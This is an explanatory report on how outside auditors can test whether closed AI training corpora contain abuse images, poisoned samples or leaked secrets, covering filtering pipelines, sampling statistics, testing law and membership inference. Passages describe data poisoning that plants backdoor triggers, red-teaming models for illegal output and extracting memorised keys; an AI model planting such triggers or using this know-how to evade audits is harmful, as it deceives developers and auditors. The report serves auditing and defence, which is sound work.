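# Whether outside auditors can detect harmful content in training data they cannot see

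## What a closed training corpus is and what an outsider can examine

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Image models learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions. The training corpus is all the material used in this process, from the long first training run to the later, much smaller rounds of fine-tuning that shape how the model behaves. A corpus is closed when the developer does not let outsiders inspect it. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, an academic or a contracted firm, must then work out without seeing the corpus whether it contains harmful material.

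Most large developers keep their training corpora closed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least disclosed subjects. Some of the drop probably comes from stricter criteria, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had tightened others. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share.

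The documents that developers have published since then give auditors little help in checking whether a particular item was in the training data. OpenAI's public summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, written for the EU's AI Act, names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and describes other public datasets only by broad type. Anthropic (2026) states in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which is too broad a description for an auditor to check a file against.

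### How data reaches the model

Most corpora start with pages scraped from the open web, though developers also license or buy data, or generate it with other AI tools, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers' policies and found that all six also train on what users type into their chatbots and on the replies. Microsoft and Meta may add data from their other products.

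The clearest account of what happens next comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes both the data and the recipe for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a count at nearly every step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. It dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

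The next step removed duplicates, which developers find by hashing. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so software measures the distance between two hashes, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a match. Removing exact copies by hashing the text cut the Olmo pool to 12.8 billion documents. A looser text-matching method that also catches near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion, and a last pass for repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar reduction on another web dataset, where exact matching with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

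Developers train a model on only some of the data that survives filtering. The Olmo team had a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens from all sources and built its main training mix from 5.9 trillion, leaving out low-quality web text and repeating the best web text up to seven times. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on long documents, and then the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A developer may therefore have collected an item that the model never learned from, so auditors have to be clear about whether they are testing what was collected or what the model learned from.

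A contaminant is an item that should not be in the corpus, and it can get past these filters in several ways. A blocklist works on web addresses, so a bad file on a respectable site gets through. Deduplication keeps one copy of each item, so the model might train on a contaminant once instead of fifty times. This is safer but makes the auditor's job harder, because fewer repetitions usually leave a fainter trace. Repeating high-quality text can have the opposite effect, since a planted document that reads well may be rated high quality and included several times.

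Closed developers seem to work in roughly the same order. OpenAI (2025) lists the exclusion of sites known for illegal or harmful material, then deduplication, then the main training and later stages. Some developers also check the content itself. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model with a 20.7-trillion-token corpus, mentions a filter model that screens for text the developer's policies prohibit. Harmful or private material can also enter during fine-tuning, because chats, human-written examples and the outputs of other models can be added without passing through the web filters. For example, a model trained on an older model's outputs can learn a password that the older model memorised.

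### Abuse images, poisoned samples and leaked secrets

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most of the world (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). A developer can hash every picture it collects, compare the hashes with child-protection organisations' databases of known images, and delete the matches before training. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all told Bloomberg that they search their training data for CSAM, The Star reported. Such searches are needed because researchers had already found known CSAM through LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links. Finding images that nobody has catalogued requires a classifier, a model that analyses the picture itself.

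The ban on possession generally covers auditors too. An auditor who may not hold a known image cannot run the obvious test, which is to see how the model responds to that image.

A poisoned sample is an item that someone adds to training data to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. No complete catalogue of poisoned samples exists, and attackers try to make them resemble the surrounding data, so an auditor can read one and see nothing wrong. The model's reaction to the trigger might reveal the sample, but only the attacker knows the trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research to warn that methods limited to inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

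Leaked secrets are passwords, access keys and similar credentials that somebody published by mistake and a crawler picked up. An access key looks like any other string of random characters to a stranger, but its owner recognises it. The owner therefore has an exact string to test for, which other auditors lack.

Developers can filter secrets out of training data, but imperfectly. For its collection of academic PDFs, the *Olmo 3* team had a language model check the first page of each document for login details, government ID numbers and private information about individuals. This check, combined with rules about which types of document people mean to publish, removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs. It would probably have missed a password that first appeared on a later page.

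### What the auditor may hold

At the lowest level of access, an auditor can only do what any customer can: give the model an input and examine the text or image it produces. With more access, the auditor can also see the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. An auditor who has the model's weights can run it privately, study the activity of its inner layers, and retrain it to see what changes.

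A company can release a model's weights and keep its training data private. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed, and the three companies averaged 30 out of 100 in that assessment. An auditor might get only an index to search or a set of fingerprints to compare with other fingerprints, or might get the data itself. Nobody can read 5.9 trillion tokens, so even an auditor with the whole corpus depends on automated tests.

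People in the field usually speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define these terms differently. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) calls its setting black-box although the auditor receives token probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies access to those probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Readers of an audit report that mentions black-box access may therefore need to check exactly what the auditor received.

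Outsiders have usually been able to examine little. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the external regulator as its standard example of an investigator who has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access depends on the developer's discretion, and access to training data is still highly limited. How much access auditors need is disputed.

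Developers have reasons for refusing more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, name trade secrets and privacy. Competitors would like to know how a developer chooses its sources and filters. OpenAI acknowledges, in its disclosure under California law, that some of its training data may include personal information, which an auditor with full access could read. A third reason is legal exposure. Anthropic settled Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion, and a searchable corpus would make it much easier for the next plaintiff to build a case. A careful arrangement can protect trade secrets and personal information while an auditor runs a test, but it can do much less about legal exposure, because the company's greatest legal risk is an accurate result.

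Sometimes the developer does not know where the data came from either. The Star reported that when Amazon found suspected CSAM in data from outside sources, the company did not have the details of origin that investigators wanted. Amazon (2026) later told the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee that it had identified web addresses, where available, for the images it had confirmed as CSAM.

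### Memorisation and error rates

Most tests from outside depend on memorisation. A model has memorised an item when training has left a trace specific to that item: the model predicts it better than comparable material it never saw, or, at the extreme, reproduces it word for word. An auditor with output probabilities can measure the milder form, often through perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens,

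$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token gets one tenth, it is 10.

Niu and colleagues treat a lower perplexity as stronger evidence that the text was in the corpus, but it is far from proof. A model can easily predict a stock legal phrase whether or not it ever saw this particular contract, so the auditor needs to compare the text with similar texts that were certainly not in the corpus. A high perplexity does not prove that the text was absent either, since a model can train on an item once and keep no measurable trace of it.

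Such tests make mistakes, so their error rates matter as much as their results. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 files, of which 100 were in the corpus. The test correctly flags 90 of those 100 as present, but also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 absent files. Its true positive rate, or recall, is 90 per cent, and its false positive rate is 1 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged files that were actually in the corpus, is only 48 per cent (90 of 189), because absent files far outnumber present ones. If only 10 of the files had been in the corpus, the same two rates would have given a precision of about 8 per cent.

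The same measures apply when a developer scans its own data for contaminants. According to its transparency report for 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, a precision of about 0.4 per cent. Amazon describes the other 99.60 per cent of the flags as false positives, which is easy to misread as the false positive rate. That rate is the share of clean items wrongly flagged, and it would be about 0.1 per cent even if Amazon had scanned only a billion clean items.

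Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a low enough match threshold can produce false matches, and an Amazon spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold. The published review covers only the flagged items, not the billions that passed, so the number of known images the scan missed, and therefore its recall, is unknown.

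Raising a test's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more items. AUC, short for "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC), summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen item from the corpus scores higher than a randomly chosen item from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two files from the corpus score 0.9 and 0.4, and two from outside score 0.6 and 0.1, the corpus file scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful for comparing tests, and Goyal and colleagues use it to rate audits for lying and manipulation. It is a poor basis for accusing a developer, because a test with a respectable AUC can still catch almost nothing when the threshold is strict enough to keep false accusations rare.

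## Deciding what to claim, how much evidence it takes and what the law allows

Before running a test, an auditor has to decide what claim the result should support. A sentence like "This model learned from abuse images" can mean that the developer collected the images (collection), that the images were still in the corpus when training began (inclusion), that they changed how the model behaves (effect), or that the model can produce similar images (capability).

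### How the four claims come apart

Evidence that a company collected harmful content does not establish that a model was trained on it. Amazon's 1.1 million flags for possible CSAM came from a scan it ran before training, so they are evidence only of what the company had gathered.

Showing that an item was in the training data also does not show that it affected the model. One abuse image among billions would probably leave the model's behavior almost unchanged, but the developer would still have broken the law by holding it. Poisoned samples matter because of their effect on the model, so a planted document that changed nothing is of little concern.

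Capability causes the most confusion, because it is the easiest of the four to see from outside. Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a related experiment by a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu. The team first tried more than twenty automated methods for finding pictures of children, which caught about 94 per cent of them. It then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, and asked each model for pictures of children wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. The models trained on filtered data could still produce these pictures, with up to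 about 10 extra queries.

The filter had missed some pictures of children, so the experiment does not prove that a model can produce a kind of image that was absent from its training data. It does show that a model's ability to produce a kind of image is a poor guide to how many such images the data contained. Failure to produce such images is no better a guide, because later safety training or an output filter can suppress what the model learned.

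Careful researchers therefore test one specific claim. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) screened LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise an existing model with little computation. They asked only whether somebody had fine-tuned an adapter directly on CSAM. They left out other routes to the same capability, such as combining several adapters or merging models, so a clean result would be little evidence of what an adapter could do in combination with others.

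Leaked secrets are an exception, because a model's ability to produce one does prove that it was in the training data. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible strings of 20 random letters and digits, so a model cannot produce a particular access key by luck or by combining other material from its training data. If the model produces the key without web access and without the auditor having typed it in, the key was in the training data in some form.

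### One item or none

An auditor can show that a contaminant is present with one confirmed example and proof that it came from the corpus. How the auditor found the example hardly matters. To show that no contaminants are present, the auditor must see the entire corpus and have a test that would recognise every contaminant in it.

Few tests can show that a corpus contains no harmful material. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds against a police database of millions of known abuse files. But the scan cannot find an image that the police have not yet added, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A developer who runs the same kind of scan over a whole corpus and finds nothing can claim only that the corpus holds no known abuse material, apart from any the scan missed.

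When the corpus is too big to check in full, the obvious alternative is a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the items are contaminants and the auditor draws *n* items at random. The chance of drawing no contaminant at all is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Researchers at Stanford confirmed 1,008 abuse images through LAION-5B, mainly by checking links that a classifier had already rated unsafe. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries, so *p*, the share of entries that lead to a confirmed image, is about 1.7 in 10 million. A random sample would need about 17.4 million entries for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 26.7 million for a 99 per cent chance.

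The numbers are of a similar size for poisoned text. In one experiment, about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. In a dataset of a billion documents, that is one in four million, so the auditor would have to sample 12 million. Reading them at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years.

These calculations assume a perfect test. If the test recognises only half of the contaminants in a sample, the sample has to double. False alarms are a worse problem, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean items would produce about 17,400 of them in the LAION-5B sample, against roughly three real abuse images. Someone legally allowed to view such images would then have to review every flagged item.

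By the same formula, an auditor who finds nothing in a sample of *n* items can say with 95 per cent confidence that the prevalence is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean entries, a dataset the size of LAION-5B could still contain up to about 17,500 abuse images. If it contained only one, the auditor would need to examine 95 per cent of the dataset, about 5.6 billion entries, for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The 3/*p* rule doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the sample is small compared with the corpus. Sampling can therefore put an upper limit on how common a contaminant is, but it can't realistically show that there is none.

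The auditor also has to control how the sample is drawn. If the developer picks the sample, the arithmetic no longer holds. If the sample comes from the pool of collected data instead of the final training mix, the auditor can draw conclusions about what was collected but not about what was included in training.

Targeted search requires checking far fewer entries than random sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick classifier marks 1 per cent of LAION-5B's entries as suspicious, and that these include nine tenths of the 1,008 images. An auditor would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the images by checking a random sample of about 193,000 suspicious entries, compared with 17.4 million entries from the whole dataset. An auditor who only wants to show presence has little reason to search any other way.

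But the auditor still would not know how common the images are. Scaling up three hits in 193,000 suspicious entries to the full dataset would give an estimate of about 90,000 images, ninety times the 1,008 known. To correct this overestimate, the auditor would need to know how many images the classifier had missed. In this example, it missed about 101, scattered over 5.8 billion unsuspicious entries, and the auditor would need a random sample of about 172 million of those entries to have a good chance of seeing even one. The 1,008 figure is a minimum because it came from a targeted search. If the true number was higher, a smaller random sample would have been enough.

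### Who may hold abuse images, and who must report them

The arithmetic works only if an auditor can look at the sample, and almost nobody is allowed to look at CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) notes that German law punishes possession as well as generation and distribution. In the US, the federal government has authorised only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, to handle the material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

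This slows even specialists. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the images. The review *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets* found that academics depend on datasets that law enforcement curates, or on substitutes from related fields. Suriyakumar and colleagues accessed the CSAM adapters for their study through authorised organisations, even though an adapter contains weights and no pictures.

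British law has a narrow defence for people who make such an image, and copying one can count as making it. Under *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, a section of the Protection of Children Act 1978, defendants must prove that making the image was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings. An auditor who was prosecuted might argue that a corpus check qualifies.

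Hash lists are easier to share because they contain no images. The main limit is that the organisations that compile them choose who may use them. They have reason to be careful, since a list could help offenders learn which images are already known. Much of the sharing is with companies that want to check their own services. For instance, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, offers small businesses a matching tool called *Image Intercept*. An outside auditor would usually have to ask the list's owner for permission and the developer for something to match against the list.

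US law puts the duty to report on companies. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence who writes about how these rules affect AI, explains in a Techdirt post that platforms must promptly report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it, but that the law explicitly does not require them to look for it. The reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and the REPORT Act of May 2024 requires companies to preserve them for a year.

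Companies have an incentive not to scan their data, because a company that scans thoroughly may report a great deal and look worse than one that never scans and so may have nothing to report. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a corpus is clean. An outside auditor who tells a company about a confirmed match could also change its legal position immediately, because the company then knows about the image.

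### Why asking a model for the image can be a crime

Suriyakumar and colleagues write that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the US, whatever the intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. That would make it illegal for auditors there to test a model's capability in the most obvious way, by asking it for such an image.

That is probably too sweeping for the US after a ruling in August 2026. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated abuse material in which no real child appears, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026), but the judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, also wants the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ashcroft*, its 2002 decision on virtual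 child pornography, reconsidered, because the justices could not have imagined AI producing such images at scale. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, had already concluded that the First Amendment protects only some AI-generated material, and not fake pornographic images of real teenage girls.

The ruling should not reassure auditors much. It concerns possession, and one appeals court's decision does not bind the others. More importantly, an auditor cannot know in advance whether the output will show a real child. A model that had memorised an abuse photograph might reproduce it, and the ruling would then not protect the auditor in the very case the audit is meant to detect.

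Pfefferkorn's analysis of testing starts from this risk. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, and here it may create illegal images. Mithani reports that no federal law protects the companies or researchers who do it. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it is no defence against a federal charge. Pfefferkorn describes testers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while real attackers face no such restraint. Thorn's David Rust-Smith said his organisation would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky.

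Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a short, narrow law creating a safe harbour, meaning immunity for testing within set limits. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter saying it won't prosecute good-faith testers, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but that would hardly work for a whole industry. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

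The main objection to immunity is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore limit it to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That seems sensible for her purpose, which is helping companies make their own models safer. It would do less for independent auditing, since an academic or a campaign group could test a model only if the company agreed to hire them.

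For now, researchers mostly work around the law. Cretu's team used harmless pictures of children wearing glasses, and Suriyakumar and colleagues designed a test that never produces an image. These workarounds are lawful, but the auditor then has to argue that results from the substitute also apply to the real thing.

### Authorised testing in the UK

Britain has gone further than the US towards giving testers a legal route. British law makes no exception for AI-generated abuse images in which no real child appears, so testers risked committing an offence if they created criminal imagery by accident, as the IWF (2025) pointed out. In November 2025 the government announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. It also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect testers' wellbeing (UK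 Government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025).

Parliament has since passed the measure. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) came into force on 29 June 2026. It lets a minister make regulations that can provide a defence for people the minister authorises, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations first. A tester without authorisation under approved regulations is in the same legal position as before the Act.

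The defence can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, along with offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* justifies that last power by the risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety rules.

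The Act covers testing a technology's capability to create prohibited material, or investigating whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. The second activity could include examining an adapter that an offender has fine-tuned on abuse images. Neither clearly covers checking whether a general-purpose corpus contains abuse images when nobody suspects the developer of including them deliberately.

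The Act also creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not come into force by late August 2026. Once it does, an auditor who keeps such an adapter for study will need a defence for possessing it as well as for any images made with it.

The testing is also voluntary. In February 2026 the minister answered a written parliamentary question from January about making it a legal requirement. He did not commit to this, but wrote that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An authorised outsider would still need the developer's cooperation for any test that an ordinary customer could not run.

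### Secrets and poisoned text

An auditor who works on leaked secrets or poisoned text has far more freedom. Reading or keeping a copy of a poisoned document is generally lawful. Finding a stranger's password in a dataset is not normally a crime either, since the relevant US offences mostly require an intent to defraud. But logging in to see whether the password still works can count as unauthorised access to a computer, so it is safer to ask the owner.

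The developer's own rules are the more common obstacle. Tests for backdoors and memorised secrets often involve trying to make a model misbehave, which the developer's usage policy may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a company can respond to a breach by closing the researcher's account or taking legal action. Losing an account is much less serious than going to prison, but it can end an audit before it is finished.

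People who look for flaws in ordinary software have better protection. Many companies promise not to take legal action against them, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, for good-faith security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that research on the safety and trustworthiness of AI lacks comparable protection. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for such protection.

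The US Copyright Office has clarified that techniques for researching AI trustworthiness do not violate the federal ban on circumventing digital locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. This removes one possible legal threat, though a company can still enforce its terms of service.

| Contaminant | Claim | Access needed | Main legal obstacle |
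|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | A known image was in the corpus | The images or their hashes, plus a list of known material | Possessing the images is a crime; the list's owner must agree to its use |
| CSAM | The model can produce such images | Queries, or the weights for a test that generates nothing | Generating the images, or trying to, can be a crime; UK testers need authorisation |
| Poisoned sample | A planted document was in the corpus | The corpus, and some way to recognise the document | Few criminal limits; the developer can refuse access |
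| Poisoned sample | A planted document changed the model | Queries or weights, and the trigger or a way to find it | Usage policies may forbid the test |
| Leaked secret | A particular key was in the corpus | The exact key, and queries, preferably with token probabilities | Usage policies; trying the key on a live system may be unauthorised access |

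## Testing whether a particular item was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test that uses a model's response to an item, such as a suspicious document or picture, to try to determine whether the model trained on it. Researchers call an item that was in the training data a member and any other item a non-member. The auditor needs the item itself and a numerical score from the model. For text, the score usually comes from token probabilities, so an auditor who can see only the finished text cannot run most versions of the test.

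### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest test uses the model's loss on an item, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training lowers the loss on the items it uses, so the auditor chooses a threshold and reports every item with a loss below it as part of the training data.

The weakness, as with any use of perplexity, is that items differ in difficulty far more than a single round of training changes them.

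Some tests try to correct for how hard a text is to predict, using only the model under test. One divides the loss by the size of the text after file compression, so that a low loss on repetitive text counts less as evidence that the text was in the training data. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, because a text that is new to the model is likely to contain a few very surprising ones.

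A better way to correct for how easy a text is to predict is to compare the target's loss with that of a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the item. If the target's loss is much lower, the easiness of the text probably does not explain the gap, because an easy text should be easy for both models. But two training runs on the same data also give slightly different losses, and an auditor cannot tell from one reference model how large such differences usually are.

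The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, measures that variation by training many reference models. (It is an "attack" because researchers developed it to study breaches of privacy.) It works as follows:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of data. About half of them will have trained on the item.
2. Measure the item's loss in every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the item and another to the losses from models that did not.
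3. Measure the item's loss in the target model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

For an item *x* with loss *ℓ(x)* in the target, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell(x))}$$

where *p*<sub>in</sub> is the curve for models trained with the item and *p*<sub>out</sub> the curve for models trained without it. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 with the item and 2.2 without it, and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. A target loss of 2.05 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the item. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the same loss would be only 1.06 times as likely, which is almost no evidence at all. The test works when one item's effect on the loss is large compared with the ordinary variation between training runs.

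### How well the strongest tests work

LiRA takes a great deal of compute, because the auditor has to train a set of models to test one. Until recently, researchers had tried it only on small models and used tests that need less compute on large ones. When those tests failed, nobody could tell whether they were too weak or the models retained too little information about each item.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to test whether attacks can determine if a particular item was in a language model's training data. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Most of the experiments used 128 reference models per test.

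When the team trained each model in the ordinary way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, LiRA did better than guessing, but its best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, the AUC was only 0.553. Detection showed no steady trend with model size under these conditions, although it improved with size when the team trained every model on the same amount of data. This makes it hard to predict how well LiRA would work on today's commercial models, which are far larger.

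Training items were easier to detect when the model had seen them twice. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. A model of the same design, trained for two passes on half the data so that the total amount of training stayed the same, had an AUC of 0.744. However, the second pass did not clearly improve detection at very low false positive rates, which are the ones that matter for an accusation.

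Results for individual items were also unstable. Many items that were in the training data had close to a one-half chance of being correctly identified, so training on the same data in a different random order could reverse the result.

Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model would reproduce the items that LiRA detected. Of the 1,000 items with the highest scores, 713 were members. But even the easiest member to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success, and the team found no correlation between an item's vulnerability to detection and its vulnerability to extraction. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss a positive membership result just because the model fails to reproduce the item.

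A more realistic experiment used an actual developer's training recipe. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They compared their model with the institute's own, which was as good a reference model as an outside auditor could hope for because it had trained on identical data apart from the insertions.

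The test rarely detected documents that the model had trained on only once. Its AUC for these documents was 0.767, but it caught only 3.8 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Adjusting each score for the noise in that document's token probabilities raised the detection rate to 8.8 per cent.

Detection rates varied widely by type of document. When the team set a separate threshold for each source, it detected 52 per cent of the posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers.

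The team also inserted some papers several times. At the same false positive rate, the test caught 6 per cent of papers that appeared once, 14 per cent of those that appeared twice, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that deduplication makes detection much harder. By contrast, the later training that turned the model into an assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect in place.

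### Why some earlier results looked much better

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models without training any reference models. Most of that success probably came from how the researchers chose their examples. They knew roughly when the developer had stopped collecting data, so they took older texts as members and newer texts as non-members. A test could then score well by distinguishing old text from new. For example, an article about the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 cannot have been in a corpus collected in 2022. A model from 2022 would assign it a low probability because it describes a later event, regardless of which other articles the model trained on.

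A team led by Debeshee Das built classifiers that used only the texts, not the model, yet beat the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks. When Banaei and colleagues compared members with non-members of equal difficulty, the plain loss test had an AUC of 0.519, and the best test without a reference model reached only 0.566.

Researchers still sometimes compare texts from different periods. In one of their four case studies, Niu and colleagues treat 105 books published by 2021 as members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. Their study of scientific papers is more convincing, because both groups came from a dataset whose creators had set some papers aside.

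### Why membership inference may never amount to proof

Better comparisons would solve the problem if auditors could always find them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for a large commercial model they cannot. The argument has five steps:

1. To convince a third party such as a judge, an accuser must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the item. In other words, the false positive rate needs a known upper limit.
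2. That rate describes how the model would have responded to this item if the developer had trained it without the item.
3. To estimate the rate directly, the accuser would have to train such models, which takes the rest of the corpus, the exact training method and enough money for several full training runs.
4. Nobody outside the company has all of these for a closed commercial model.
5. The available substitutes measure something else, so they cannot supply the missing limit.

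In symbols, if *D*₀ is the training data without the item *x*, and the test accuses the developer whenever its score *T* falls in a region *S*, the rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right]$$

The false positive rate is a probability over the models *f* that the developer could have trained without *x*. Accusers usually run the test on a single model instead, using many other items that were certainly absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues show that the two rates can differ widely. Suppose half of all models trained without *x* happen to predict *x* very well, while no model predicts any other absent item well. The test will raise no false alarms on the other items, but its actual false positive rate for *x* is 50 per cent.

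An accuser can avoid this problem by ranking the item among alternatives. The item must have been drawn at random from a pool of, for example, 1,000, and the rest of the pool must have stayed out of training. If the item was also left out, it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking in the top ten. This limit holds only if the draw was random and the item's selection did not otherwise influence the training data. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, and on whether real documents can meet those conditions.

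Documents written after the developer's cutoff date don't work as a comparison group for older documents because the two groups differ in other ways besides whether the model was trained on them. Documents from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but using them limits the auditor to testing items from that short window. The cutoff date may also be inaccurate, or the developer may have collected the source being tested long before it.

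Comparing a published text with its author's unpublished drafts can wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the published text, even though both have the same author and subject. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A developer leaves out the novels and trains a model only on freely licensed text such as Wikipedia. The model will still predict the published novel better than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the novels, even though Rowling chose the name at random.

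This seems right as an argument about proof against a closed model, but the test can still provide leads, since an auditor deciding which records to request can tolerate an uncertain error rate. The third and fourth steps are also weaker for small models and LoRA adapters, which take little compute to retrain. For a full model, Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92 per cent of the ideal reference's advantage over guessing. But they could use one only because the Allen Institute publishes its data, and an auditor can search an open corpus for the item directly.

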